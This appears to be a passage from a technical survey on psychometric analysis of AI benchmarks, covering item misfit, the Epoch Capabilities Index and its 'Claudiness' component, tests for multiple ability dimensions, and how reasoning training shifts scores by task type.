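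Land and Bikel deleted no flagged items, but their method has a milder version of the problem. They set the ability scale using only the 16,300 items that correlated above 0.2 with the rest of their benchmark section, then judged every item against that scale. This stops wrong answer keys from distorting the scale, but also prevents a minority skill from influencing it. The item model predicted answers worst in the sections with the most flagged items. Either wrong keys or a second ability that matters more in those sections would explain this.

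Some studies attribute misfit to faulty items without checking the items. In *Lost in Benchmarks?*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2025) fitted a four-parameter item model to the answers of 12 language models on 41,871 items. They found low ceilings on many items in GPQA Diamond and TheoremQA, a collection of problems that require theorems, and attributed these ceilings to flawed question design. GPQA Diamond includes only questions that two independent experts answered correctly, so widespread ambiguity seems unlikely there. With only 12 language models, it is also hard to tell a flawed question from one that needs a skill most of them lacked.

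A benchmark can also misfit because its purpose differs from that of the others. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) found that a single-ability model fitted an older leaderboard poorly, and noted that one of the leaderboard's benchmarks, TruthfulQA, measures resistance to biases while the others mostly measure cognitive ability. It's safer to keep a misfitting item until someone has explained the misfit, as Song and Hong did with their two malware items.

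### Telling a faulty item from a missing ability

The most direct check is for experts to read the flagged items. A flagged item with no fault is a false alarm to someone cleaning a benchmark, but it may be the most interesting item on the list to a forecaster. In the best *Fantastic Bugs* result, 8 of the 50 questions had no fault. About 166 of Land and Bikel's 874 also had none, if GPT-5.4 judged them correctly.

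Expert review matters most for hard questions with tempting wrong options. Land and Bikel's test flagged six GPQA Diamond questions whose labels they assumed were correct. Weak models seemed to guess almost at random on these questions, while stronger models converged on the same plausible wrong answer. Success therefore fell as ability rose, as it also does when the answer key is wrong. Land and Bikel acknowledge that response data cannot distinguish these questions from mislabeled ones.

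Which wrong answers the models gave can also help explain misfit, but a table of right and wrong answers doesn't record this. If strong models from several developers all choose the same "wrong" option, the likely cause is a bad key or an option that misleads them all. If they lack a skill, their wrong answers should be more scattered, and models that have the skill should choose the keyed answer.

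The next check is whether the misfit is clustered by content and by type of model, as expected if an ability is missing, or scattered, as expected from isolated wrong keys. But faulty items can cluster too. Land and Bikel flagged 32% of the hard chat items in RM-Bench, a test of how well models judge responses, compared with under 1% of the items in a multiple-choice maths benchmark. The doubtful chat labels came from one construction rule, which pairs a very short "correct" response with a detailed one that contains a planted error. The short response is often too brief to be useful.

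Grading faults can also cluster by model. A model family that habitually writes "$7.00" would lose marks on every GSM8K question about money, which could look like a weakness in financial arithmetic.

Land and Bikel's panel contains a clearer sign of a real difference between types of model. It included six reward models, which score other models' answers during training. When ability was estimated separately for each section, the reward models did better than their own average on choosing between responses and worse on factual questions. This specialisation was modest, with gaps typically of 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations of ability. One reward model, Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, agreed with 78% of the labels that the test had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for its peers. Because only one model did this, contamination or tuning to the benchmark is a more likely explanation than a new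 dimension of ability.

HarmBench, which tests whether AI models refuse harmful requests, shows misfit that clusters by content. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, analysed 81 models' results on 398 of HarmBench's items. They compared item models by log-loss on held-out answers, which is the negative of the average log score, so lower is better. The best single-ability model scored 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests inside a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text scored 0.258, equivalent to raising the typical probability of the observed outcome from 72% to 77%. A three-ability model that learned its own item groups scored 0.284, so the content labels helped.

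Stewart and colleagues also compared OpenAI and Anthropic models of the same overall ability and found that the two groups differed on a handful of items. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched the models on ability within the same type of content. Isolated wrong labels would be unlikely to follow content this closely, but a consistent grading bias could, because two language models graded every answer and only a perfect score from both counted as a pass. For example, if the graders were unusually strict about copyrighted text, that strictness could have created part of the apparent copyright ability. Having people regrade a sample of those answers would test this.

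## Residual patterns in the Epoch Capabilities Index

Misfit can also vary with an AI model's developer, a pattern that a few faulty questions are unlikely to cause. In the Epoch Capabilities Index, Anthropic's Claude models have tended to score higher than predicted on software tasks and lower than predicted on mathematics and some vision tests. These gaps are small compared with the general trend. Whether they are specific to one company's models or part of a second dimension depends on why benchmark scores rise together.

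### From benchmark scores to one number

The index predicts an AI model's score on a benchmark as σ(α(C − D)), where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope. Ho and colleagues fitted this formula to their 1,324 scores by minimizing the squared residuals plus a small penalty on extreme parameter values.

The index has since grown from 179 AI models and 38 benchmarks to 264 and 59, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. Its scale puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. If an AI model has several scores on one benchmark, for example at different effort settings, Epoch AI uses the highest. It also rescales scores so that random guessing earns zero and, where it knows a benchmark's error rate, so that the best achievable score counts as 100%. The error correction is large for the original version of FrontierMath, a set of very hard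 maths problems, because at least 40% of the problems had errors. The correction raises every AI model's score by the same factor, so it can't fix errors that lower one developer's scores more than another's.

The same residual can represent different amounts of ability on different benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates a slope of 0.08 for WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks, and 0.21 for ARC-AGI, a set of grid puzzles. An AI model that scores 60% where the formula predicts 50% has performed like a model rated 5 points higher if the benchmark is WeirdML, and 2 points higher if it is ARC-AGI.

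Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian fit in November 2026. Álvarez and Barry (2026) say in *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* that the change gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. The new version gives each benchmark its own noise level. This is sensible because some benchmarks are noisier than others, but it can hide misfit, much as a low discrimination can. If a benchmark draws on a second ability, its scores scatter more widely around the curve, and the fit treats the scatter as noise. The benchmark then has less influence on the estimated abilities. Doubling its noise level cuts its weight to roughly a quarter.

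A good fit to the general index is almost no evidence that hacking skill follows general ability. The general pool contains almost no cybersecurity benchmarks, as Epoch AI acknowledges in *Domain-specific ECI*, and Epoch AI had to add 34 of them to build a separate cyber index. In Ho and colleagues' data, most scores on the hacking benchmark Cybench were close to the bottom of the scale, where the curve is flat and even large differences in skill leave small residuals.

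### Which residuals stand out

The formula's R² (the share of the variation in a benchmark's scores that it accounts for) averaged 0.71 on benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 on those with more than 40. Over all the data, the typical (root-mean-square) error was about 10 percentage points, far more than chance would produce on a benchmark of a thousand questions.

R² also depends on how much the AI models' scores vary. With errors of 10 points, R² is 0.84 on a benchmark whose scores have a standard deviation of 25 points, but 0.56 on one with a standard deviation of 15. If a benchmark covers several generations of AI models, the formula can have a high R² on it and still be poor at separating AI models released in the same month.

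On SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI models can fix real software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues call this weak evidence that Anthropic has concentrated on code and Google DeepMind on multimodal tasks, which mix text with images or other media.

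Different test conditions probably don't explain the coding gap, because Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified itself with a consistent setup. It takes the GeoBench scores from external sources.

Tuning to particular benchmarks is harder to rule out. Ho and colleagues split recent benchmarks into nine on which at least one major developer had published a score and ten on which none had. Estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on the first group, or about a fifth of a year of frontier progress. Random splits of the benchmarks often produced gaps that large, with p-values from 0.10 to 0.37. But this test averages over all the AI models, so it could easily miss one company's tuning to one benchmark.

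### Claudiness

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, from late 2025, applied principal component analysis to scores from many benchmarks rather than to residuals, so general ability should appear as the first component.

The first component captured about half the variance. Twelve benchmarks, with weights between 0.19 and 0.30, made up 80% of it. All the weights were positive, as one would expect if a single ability raised every score. In a parallel analysis, the second component was borderline and the rest were no larger than noise. Seven benchmarks made up just over 80% of the second component.

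| Benchmark | What it tests | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| The Agent Company | Office work at a simulated company | +0.42 |
| OSUniverse | Operating a computer through its screen | +0.37 |
| OSWorld | Operating a computer through its screen | +0.35 |
| Factorio Learning Environment | Building factories in a video game | +0.33 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos | −0.35 |
| VPCT | Physical reasoning from pictures | −0.28 |
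| FrontierMath Tier 4 | The hardest FrontierMath problems | −0.26 |

The author first thought the component reflected being good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and maths. A colleague immediately said it described Claude. The five AI models that scored highest on it were all Claude models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, and the five that scored lowest were all from OpenAI.

The nickname "Claudiness" fits, but it is less clear what skill the component measures. Ho and colleagues summarise it as strong coding with poor vision and maths. However, the largest positive weights are on computer use and office work, and the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified isn't among the top seven. A general weakness in vision also doesn't fit well, since the computer-use benchmarks OSWorld and OSUniverse both require an AI model to read a screen. The evidence for poor maths comes largely from FrontierMath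 Tier 4, which has many faulty problems.

The component seems to be more than another measure of progress. GPT-5 and GPT-4o-mini are both at the OpenAI end, although Ho and colleagues' ability estimates for them differ by a full unit, or nearly two years of frontier progress. But with OpenAI at one end and Anthropic at the other, the component might reflect OpenAI's priorities as much as Anthropic's. Related AI models also aren't fully independent test-takers, so the effective sample is smaller than the number of models, which further weakens a borderline result.

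Missing scores are a further problem, because principal component analysis needs a complete table and most AI models have scores on only some benchmarks. Epoch AI kept benchmarks created since 2023 and AI models with at least eight scores, then filled each gap with a weighted average from the five most similar AI models. Suppose a Claude model has no OSUniverse score, and its five nearest neighbours are three Claude models that scored 50% and two other models that scored 30%. With equal weights, the filled-in score would be 42%, and the analysis would treat it as a real result.

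Filling gaps with neighbours' scores can strengthen both components. Neighbours tend to have similar overall ability, so the filled-in scores follow the general trend more closely than real ones would. If the neighbours also come from the same company, the filled-in scores copy the family's profile. For a fair parallel analysis, the random tables need the same gaps, filled by the same method.

### The pattern in 2026

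Epoch AI has since begun to measure the gaps directly. For its domain-specific indices, it keeps each benchmark's difficulty and slope from the general fit and re-estimates each AI model's ability from the benchmarks in one domain. An AI model that scores 160 in maths and 155 overall does as well on maths benchmarks as expected of one rated 160 overall. This is close to comparing two sets of items, which Sinharay recommends when an analyst already suspects a particular class.

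Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (May 2026) found a software advantage on this measure in most generations of Claude, including recent ones. The maths deficit may be shrinking, since the maths ratings of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were both within one point of their general ratings.

Barry and Lee (2026) reported in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that the ranking still depended on the domain in September. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166, ahead of Claude Fable 5.1 at 164, and set a maths record of 170. In software, Fable scored higher, with 167 to Astra's 164.

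These gaps amount to a few months of progress. The frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024 (Barry, 2026, *The ECI frontier has advanced by 14 points per year*), so Fable's three-point software lead equals less than three months of progress. The gaps somewhat understate specialisation, because the general index includes the domain's own benchmarks. If maths carried a quarter of the index's weight, Astra's four-point gap between maths and the general index would imply a 5.3-point gap between maths and everything else.

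A gap of two or three points in one AI model is weak evidence by itself. The 90% interval for OpenAI's o3 on the general index runs from 145.3 to 148.5, and a domain rating may rest on only two benchmarks. An advantage that recurs across most generations is better evidence, although successive Claude models are not independent.

The domain indices cannot show that AI models in general are improving faster in one domain than in others. Suppose every developer's models began improving twice as fast at maths as at everything else. Maths scores would rise faster as general ability rose, so the general fit would give maths benchmarks steeper slopes, and the maths index would still rise at the general pace. Epoch AI therefore warns against using these indices to compare long-term progress between domains. They can still reveal a sudden jump or a change in one company's relative position.

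### Correlations within and between categories

If maths, coding and reasoning were largely separate skills, benchmarks of the same kind should agree much more closely than benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI tested this with rank correlations, which compare how two benchmarks order the AI models that took both. The median was 0.73 over all pairs, 0.79 within categories and 0.68 between them. (Its more detailed analysis gives the last two figures in the opposite order, apparently by mistake.)

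The small difference suggests that the categories mostly measure the same thing. Even two tests of the same skill correlate imperfectly, so 0.79 is a rough ceiling. Dividing 0.68 by 0.79 gives an estimated correlation of about 0.86 between the skills themselves. Levy's simulations showed that extra abilities are hard to detect when skills correlate that strongly.

However, much of the correlation may come from AI models improving over time. Epoch AI points out that any benchmark taken by both very old and very new AI models will rank them in much the same order. For example, METR Time Horizons, which measures how long a task AI models can complete, has results for models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025). Suppose two skills share a trend with a standard deviation of 2 logits, and each also varies independently with a standard deviation of 1 logit. They would correlate at 0.8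 over the whole period. Among AI models released within a few months of each other, where the trend's standard deviation is only 0.5 logits, they would correlate at 0.2. Some pairs of benchmarks also had as few as five AI models in common, too few for a reliable correlation.

### Deep and contingent worlds

*Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* offers two explanations for the large first component. In one, which it calls the "deep" world, a single underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated. A developer can only raise that ability, which improves performance on all of the tasks.

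In the "contingent" world, AI models have many separate abilities, and developers must do unrelated work to improve each one. Scores still rise together because customers want AI models that can do many things, so each developer invests in all the abilities at once.

AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, was superhuman at Go and useless for anything else. Early large language models, by contrast, learned to predict the next word of largely unfiltered web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks.

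The deep and contingent worlds can produce the same table of scores, so the scores alone are not enough to determine which explanation is right. Suppose an AI model's result on each benchmark, in logits, is the sum of a shared part and a part specific to that benchmark. The shared part is general ability in the deep world and the developer's total spending on training in the contingent world. If the two parts have equal variance and there are 30 benchmarks, the first principal component captures 52% of the variance in either world, with equal positive weights on every benchmark.

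The difference between the deep and contingent worlds matters to a forecaster because the trend would continue for different reasons in each. In the deep world, models gain a dangerous skill as part of general progress, whether or not anyone trains for it. In the contingent world, they gain it when someone pays to develop it or a closely related skill, and broad progress lasts only as long as the investment does.

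Epoch AI considers Claudiness slight evidence for the contingent world, because Anthropic concentrated on agentic coding and its AI models did not become exceptional at advanced maths as a by-product. The maths gap has recently narrowed, but this doesn't settle the matter. Anthropic may have started investing in maths, or improved general ability may have raised its models' maths performance. Epoch AI considers developers' heavy spending on specialised training data stronger evidence. But developers could be buying that data even if training on one kind of task also improves performance on many others.

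A new benchmark of an unusual skill could help test this, provided no AI model had trained on it. If one deep ability underlies the scores, results on the new benchmark should follow the general index closely. Epoch AI sees two difficulties with this test. Outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't be sure which skills are unusual. And benchmarks on which the best AI models do badly attract the most attention, so well-known benchmarks may make abilities look more separate than they are.

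A controlled training experiment would avoid much of this uncertainty. A developer could give a copy of an AI model extra training on software alone, then test both versions on maths and vision. If the copy gained five index points in software and about five in the other domains, that would favour the deep world, while a gain only in software would favour the contingent one. Ordinary releases are much harder to interpret because developers usually change many parts of the training at once.

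## Tests of whether a second dimension predicts held-out scores

If AI models differ in a second ability, an item model that includes it should better predict scores left out of the fit. A component such as "Claudiness" is derived from the same scores it describes, so it may partly reflect chance. Several recent studies have tested extra abilities on held-out scores, sometimes alongside older rules for counting dimensions, and the two kinds of test can disagree on the same data.

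### Two verdicts on one leaderboard

Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, applied both kinds of test to a leaderboard run by Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The July 2026 data cover 421 configurations, each an AI model at one reasoning or effort setting, on 12 benchmarks. Four of the benchmarks are "economic", meaning they imitate paid work, such as professional writing or banking tasks. The main results come from the 96 configurations that had scores on all 12 benchmarks.

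Zhu first used parallel analysis to count factors, the unobserved abilities that several benchmarks share. The largest eigenvalue was 9.53, above the cut-off of 1.79 from random data of the same size. The second was 0.91, below its cut-off of 1.57. By this rule, which Zhu chose before the analysis, the benchmarks measure one ability.

Zhu also extracted three factors. The first accounted for 74.5% of the variance that the benchmarks share, and configurations with higher scores on it tended to be newer. Subtracting a straight-line trend in release date from every benchmark lowered the share to 59.6%, but the size of this drop is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −5.3 to +32.7 percentage points. The 74.5% also depends on the score scale. It rose to 91.8% when Zhu converted percentage scores to logits, and to 94.5% with ranks.

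Zhu held out each economic benchmark in turn and predicted its scores from the other 11, using either their average or three factors. The average explained 77% of the variation, and the three factors explained 81%. On a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1, using the factors instead of the average reduced the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055), or about a sixth.

Both verdicts can be right because parallel analysis is a much stricter test. The eigenvalues of 12 benchmarks add up to 12, so a first eigenvalue of 9.53 leaves only 2.47 for the other eleven. A second factor would have needed 64% of that remainder to pass. Zhu attributes the result partly to the small sample, but adding configurations alone would not have changed it, because the cut-offs fall to 1 with a very large sample and the second eigenvalue, 0.91, would still be too low.

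A fairer comparison would use simulated data with one strong general ability. If that ability affected all 12 benchmarks equally, noise would produce a second eigenvalue of only about 0.4. One unusually noisy benchmark could raise it, so 0.91 does not prove that there is a second ability, but the rule was unlikely to detect one even if it existed.

Three factors predict held-out scores better than a plain average, but this does not prove that there is more than one ability. A plain average gives noisy benchmarks the same weight as precise ones, while three factors allow different weights, which could improve prediction even if there were only one ability. The relationship between ability and benchmark scores can also be curved. On CritPt, a very hard physics benchmark, most configurations score near zero and a few strong ones score much higher. A straight line based on one average misses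 that bend, but a combination of several factors can partly reproduce it. Repeating the prediction test on logit scores would help to separate these explanations.

The gain also depends on the prediction method. Zhu obtained it with ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks weights towards zero. With random forests and gradient boosting, which repeatedly split the data into groups, the three factors increased the error by 0.23 and 0.18. Zhu notes that these tree methods predicted worse even from the average alone, and had only 96 configurations to learn from. They also split on one factor at a time, so they are bad at combining three factors into a general trend. The reversal probably reflects the limits of tree methods on small samples more than the number of abilities.

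Even if the extra structure is real, it is not specifically economic. The three factors improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks by slightly more, 0.048 on average. When Zhu held out Terminal-Bench v2.1, a test of command-line work, the predictors still included the closely related Terminal-Bench Hard. A forecaster interested in a new dangerous capability may not have such a closely related benchmark.

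### Removing the effect of model size

Zhu's date adjustment follows an earlier adjustment for model size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025). Kearns used the scores of 4,395 open-weight models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard. Removing an S-shaped trend in the number of parameters from these scores lowered the average correlation between tasks from 0.64 to 0.48. Larger models tend to be better at everything, which accounts for some of the correlation, but most of it remained. Parallel analysis suggested five factors before the adjustment and six after.

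Kearns argues that researchers who factor-analyze raw scores mistake model size for an ability. The largest factor held 72% of the shared variance in the raw scores but only 41% in Kearns's preferred model, which converts scores to logits and adds model size. However, the logit conversion alone reduced the largest factor's share to 41%, with 37% in the second factor. Adding size made almost no difference to the largest factor's share.

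In Zhu's data, the same kind of conversion made the first factor more dominant. These shares depend heavily on the measurement scale and on how the analyst divides variance between correlated factors, so they are a poor guide to how many abilities a forecaster needs.

Kearns also ran a test close to forecasting, using the lowest 80% of scores on each held-out task to learn how the task depends on the estimated abilities, then predicting the top 20%. The preferred model had an average squared error of 1.16, compared with 1.47 for principal components and 3.56 for model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and the temporal sequences task alone accounted for about 70% of it. The preferred model and principal components both used five dimensions, so comparing them can't show whether five dimensions predict better than one.

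### A real dimension worth 0.0003 nats

Paquin and Jain (2026), in *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?*, used individual answers rather than averages, from 1,000 open-weight models on all 14,042 MMLU questions. They compared a single-ability item model with one that had separate abilities for STEM and non-STEM subjects, using the MMLU designers' grouping. They hid a random 5% of the answers, fitted both item models to the rest, and scored the predictions for the hidden ones.

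The two-ability model's log score was better by 243.6 nats (units of natural logarithm), which is 8.2 standard errors above zero. But there were 703,696 hidden answers, so the gain per answer was

243.6 / 703,696 ≈ 0.0003 nats.

If the single-ability model gave the actual result a probability of 70%, the two-ability model would typically give it about 70.02%. The gain is small because the two abilities are almost the same, with an estimated correlation of 0.965. The figure of 8.2 standard errors probably overstates the certainty, because the 1,000 AI models include only 869 distinct ones, from 50 combinations of base family and size.

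Statistical significance here means confidence that the correlation is below 1. Practical significance depends on how wrong a decision based on one number would be. Paquin and Jain considered someone who chooses models for STEM work by taking the top 50 by total MMLU score. Of those 50, 22% would not be in the top 50 on STEM questions. Ranking models on a random set of questions as large as the STEM set displaces 14% of the 50, and ranking them on random groups of 19 whole subjects also displaces 22%. By this measure, STEM is therefore no more distinct than an arbitrary group of subjects.

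Even if a second dimension improves predictions only slightly on average, using a single dimension can still cause large errors for a few models. Standardised STEM and non-STEM abilities were within 0.25 standard deviations of each other for 83.5% of models, but Qwen2-72B's STEM ability was 0.88 standard deviations higher. On a question with a discrimination of 1, a difference of 0.88 raises the chance of success from 50% to 71%. Forecasters follow the most capable models, and one unusual model among them can matter more than the average over a thousand.

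Separating STEM questions from the rest may also be the wrong way to find a second dimension. Paquin and Jain compared model families at the same estimated ability, with Llama models as the reference group. Between 30% and 45% of questions showed moderate or large differential item functioning for Yi, Mixtral and Solar models. Some of this is probably because each family contains nearly identical models that share the same quirks. Still, it suggests that models differ in ways that a STEM ability does not capture.

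### Larger gains on refusal tests

Extra abilities improve predictions much more on HarmBench, where Stewart and colleagues lowered the log-loss from 0.322 to 0.258 by separating three types of request. Their single-ability model already allowed for a minimum pass rate.

The estimated gain from adding abilities depends heavily on which single-ability model is the baseline. The two-parameter model scored 0.470, worse than the Rasch model's 0.330. Since the Rasch model is a special case of the two-parameter model, the cause is probably poor estimation or overfitting. Using the two-parameter model as the baseline would have given an estimated gain of 0.212 nats per answer, more than three times the 0.064 from the fairer comparison.

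Most of the gain comes from the copyright items. When Stewart and colleagues removed them, separating direct requests from scenarios lowered the log-loss only from 0.293 to 0.278. They suggest that whether a model reproduces protected text depends mostly on what it memorised and much less on its tendency to refuse.

| Test | Separate abilities | Gain per held-out answer (nats) | Typical relative increase in the probability of the actual result |
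|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | STEM, non-STEM | 0.0003 | 0.03% |
| HarmBench without copyright | Direct requests, scenarios | 0.015 | 1.5% |
| HarmBench | Direct requests, scenarios, copyright | 0.064 | 6.6% |

The extra abilities also reduced the number of items on which equally able OpenAI and Anthropic models differed. There were 13 such items with one overall ability, but only one with a separate ability for each type of request. When Stewart and colleagues instead grouped the items by type of harm, two remained, both about cybercrime.

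The developers' models may still behave differently despite the drop from 13 items to one. Each narrower ability is estimated from the same items the analyst is checking, so a real difference between developers can shift the ability estimates instead of showing up in individual items. For example, if Anthropic's models refused every cyber request more often, their estimated cyber ability would be higher and no single item would stand out.

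### When there are too few models

Sharma, Nadela and Matteson (2026), in *Dimensionality and Measurement Precision in HLE's Multiple-Choice Subset*, studied 29 models' answers to 428 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test with eight subject areas. Subject labels explained 3.5% of the variation in the main components of the answers, compared with an average of 3.1% in data simulated with a single ability. Only a value above 4.2% would have been significant. Residual correlations were almost the same within subjects as between them, with a standardised difference of 0.016.

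They then simulated groups of subjects with separate abilities to see what the checks could detect with 29 models. The table gives the share of simulated data sets in which each check found the extra abilities. The ranges cover simulations with two and three abilities.

| True correlation between abilities | Questions cluster by subject | Residual correlations | Subjects rank models differently |
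|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 33–37% | 26–37% | 13–14% |
| 0.8 | 79% | 55–72% | 26–31% |
| 0.7 | 97% | 72–87% | 50–56% |
| 0.5 | 100% | 84–97% | 80–97% |

The study is therefore good evidence against clearly separate subject abilities, but it would usually fail to detect two abilities correlated at 0.9, let alone at MMLU's correlation of 0.965.

One check did reject a single ability. Across pairs of subjects, the median correlation between models' rankings was 0.43. Data simulated with a single ability gave a median of 0.68 on average, and a median as low as 0.43 less than 1% of the time. A median of 0.43 is typical of abilities correlated at 0.5 to 0.6, but the clustering check would almost certainly have detected abilities that distinct, and it did not. The simulations may partly explain this conflict, because they reused question parameters that Sharma and colleagues had estimated from the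 same 29 models, and those estimates were somewhat unstable.

With even fewer models, fitting several abilities may not work at all. Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, tried two- and three-ability models on 15 benchmarks, most of them with answers from only 12 AI models. They ran each fit several times and checked whether the runs agreed using R-hat, a statistic that should be close to 1. It exceeded the usual limit of 1.05 on 14 benchmarks with two abilities and 14 with three. Using up to 32 attempts per question did not solve the problem.

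Sun and colleagues reasonably kept a single-ability model for estimating difficulty, but an unstable two-ability fit is not evidence that only one ability exists. Unless the analyst ties each ability to particular items, the two abilities can swap places without changing any prediction, so separate runs may give different estimates even with plenty of data.

### What each design can detect

Parallel analysis against independent random data finds extra abilities that account for a large share of the total variation. Held-out prediction can find much smaller ones, but only if the analyst can estimate them well. *AI Cartography* shows this difficulty using answers from more than 4,000 models on six benchmarks. It measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen wrong one. The AUC was 0.90 with a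 single ability and 0.95 with six unrelated abilities, one per benchmark. With six correlated abilities it was only 0.73, even though they fit the original data slightly better than a single ability did.

The correlated version includes the other two as special cases, so it could have matched their predictions with the right parameter values. Its low score therefore suggests overfitting or poor estimation. Neither a failed prediction test nor a good fit to the original data is enough to decide whether an extra ability exists.

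Zhu could find a modest gain with only 96 configurations because benchmark averages have little noise. Individual answers can reveal skills that averages hide, but they are far noisier. For a gain as small as MMLU's to reach two standard errors, an analyst would need about 42,000 held-out answers, more than three times the size of the entire Humanity's Last Exam data set.

None of these tests matches the forecaster's problem, which is to predict the scores of a future model that nobody has tested. Paquin and Jain could estimate a model's STEM ability from its other STEM answers, and Zhu had other configurations' scores on the held-out benchmark. A closer test would fit one-ability and two-ability item models to the scores of AI models released before some date, then compare how well each predicts the cyber scores of AI models released later.

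## Reasoning-trained models, narrow specialists and models with knowledge removed

Scores alone cannot separate two abilities that always rise together, but reasoning training, specialist training and the removal of training data can each change one ability much more than the others. If evaluators can test the same AI model with and without such a change, the difference on each type of task shows which abilities can change separately, and is much more helpful for this than infit and outfit.

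### A gain that infit and outfit miss

A test has twenty items of difficulty 0. Ten test recall of a fact and ten need several steps of working. An AI model with an ability of 0 solves half of each kind on average. Reasoning training then adds 2 logits to its ability on the multi-step items only, so its expected success rate stays at 50% on the recall items and rises to 88% on the multi-step items. Its overall expected success rate is now 69%, so the Rasch model estimates the AI model's ability at ln(0.69/0.31) = 0.80 and predicts 69% success on every item. The average residual is −0.19 on the recall items and +0.19 on the multi-step items.

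Infit and outfit both equal exactly 1. All twenty items have the same difficulty, so they have the same predicted probability P, and the fitted ability makes P equal to the share of correct answers. Correct answers then contribute 1 − P to the average of z² and wrong ones contribute P, so outfit is 1. Infit weights all the items equally here, so it is also 1. The likelihood index lz is exactly 0 for the same reason, and its corrected version is undefined because the formula divides zero by zero. None of these results depends on which items the AI model solved, so they would be the same whether it failed only recall items or spread its failures evenly.

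When the two kinds of item differ in difficulty, the same 2-logit gain can raise or lower infit and outfit. The table gives average values for a long test with equal numbers of each kind.

| Recall difficulty | Multi-step difficulty | Infit | Outfit | Recall residual | Multi-step residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1 | 1.36 | 1.76 | −0.17 | +0.17 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | −0.19 | +0.19 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.72 | 0.66 | −0.12 | +0.12 |

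In the top row, the AI model does unexpectedly well on hard items and badly on easy ones, the kind of misfit these statistics detect. In the bottom row, the training widens a gap that the Rasch model already predicts, so the answers look unusually regular, which few analysts would investigate.

Grouping the residuals by content works in all three cases. Averaging within a group of items reduces chance variation but keeps any shift that the whole group shares. Infit and outfit lose this information because they square each residual, which removes its sign. Grouping still needs enough items. The 38-point gap between the halves has a standard error of about 21 points with ten items of each kind, and 6.5 points with a hundred of each.

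Reasoning training causes differential item functioning. Recall items are 0.8 logits harder and multi-step items 1.2 logits easier for a reasoning-trained AI model than for an ordinary one with the same estimated ability of 0.80. The training didn't change the model's recall, which appears worse because its estimated ability rose. From the trained model's answers alone, an analyst couldn't distinguish a 2-logit gain in one skill from a smaller gain combined with a loss in the other. Testing the same model before training would distinguish them, so paired results are much more useful than results from a large cohort of unrelated models.

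### Reasoning gains by type of task

Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* compares reasoning models with their likely predecessors, such as OpenAI's o1 with GPT-4o. Scores showed essentially no improvement on about 10% of the benchmarks and rose by more than 5 percentage points on most of the others. Gains were large on Mock AIME, a set of competition maths problems, but close to zero on GeoBench, where an AI model guesses where a photo was taken, and on a creative writing benchmark.

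The same analysis estimated that the older model would have needed about nine times as much training compute to match o1 on GPQA Diamond. If a single ability explained all the scores, every benchmark should give roughly the same multiple. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a long thinking budget, the multiple was four times as high on Mock AIME as on GPQA Diamond. This is only weak evidence against a single ability, because the estimates for different versions ranged from 1 to 100 and some of the pairings of older and newer models are guesses. For example, nobody outside Anthropic knows whether Claude 3.7 Sonnet is simply its predecessor with reasoning training added.

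Some AI models let the user switch thinking on and off, which removes the doubt about pairing. In *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025) tested six of these models without web access on SimpleQA, which asks for single facts, and FRAMES, which asks questions that combine several facts. The table also gives each gain in logits because several of the scores are close to zero.

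| AI model | SimpleQA, off → on | Gain (logits) | FRAMES, off → on | Gain (logits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 20.1% → 41.4% | +1.0 | 14.6% → 64.9% | +2.4 |
| GPT-5 mini | 15.0% → 22.1% | +0.5 | 22.0% → 47.1% | +1.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.6% → 22.4% | +0.7 | 16.9% → 32.8% | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 23.0% → 25.9% | +0.2 | 50.4% → 52.8% | +0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 3.8% → 3.3% | −0.1 | 8.3% → 17.0% | +0.8 |
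| Qwen3-14B | 4.0% → 3.4% | −0.2 | 8.6% → 18.3% | +0.9 |

Five of the six gained more on FRAMES, and for GPT-5 and the two Qwen models the gap is around a logit or more. This pattern resembles the twenty-item example, but much of GPT-5's gap seems to come from a greater willingness to answer multi-step questions when it thinks. The prompt told most of the models, including GPT-5, to answer only when sure. GPT-5 answered just 25% of the FRAMES questions without thinking and 80% with thinking. Among the questions it answered, its accuracy rose from 58% to 81% on FRAMES and from 45% to 74% on SimpleQA, so recall improved at least as much. This comparison is rough because the answered questions differ between the two modes. Qwen3-14B still shows a gap when only answered questions are counted. Its accuracy on those rose from 19% to 35% on FRAMES and only from 8% to 9% on SimpleQA.

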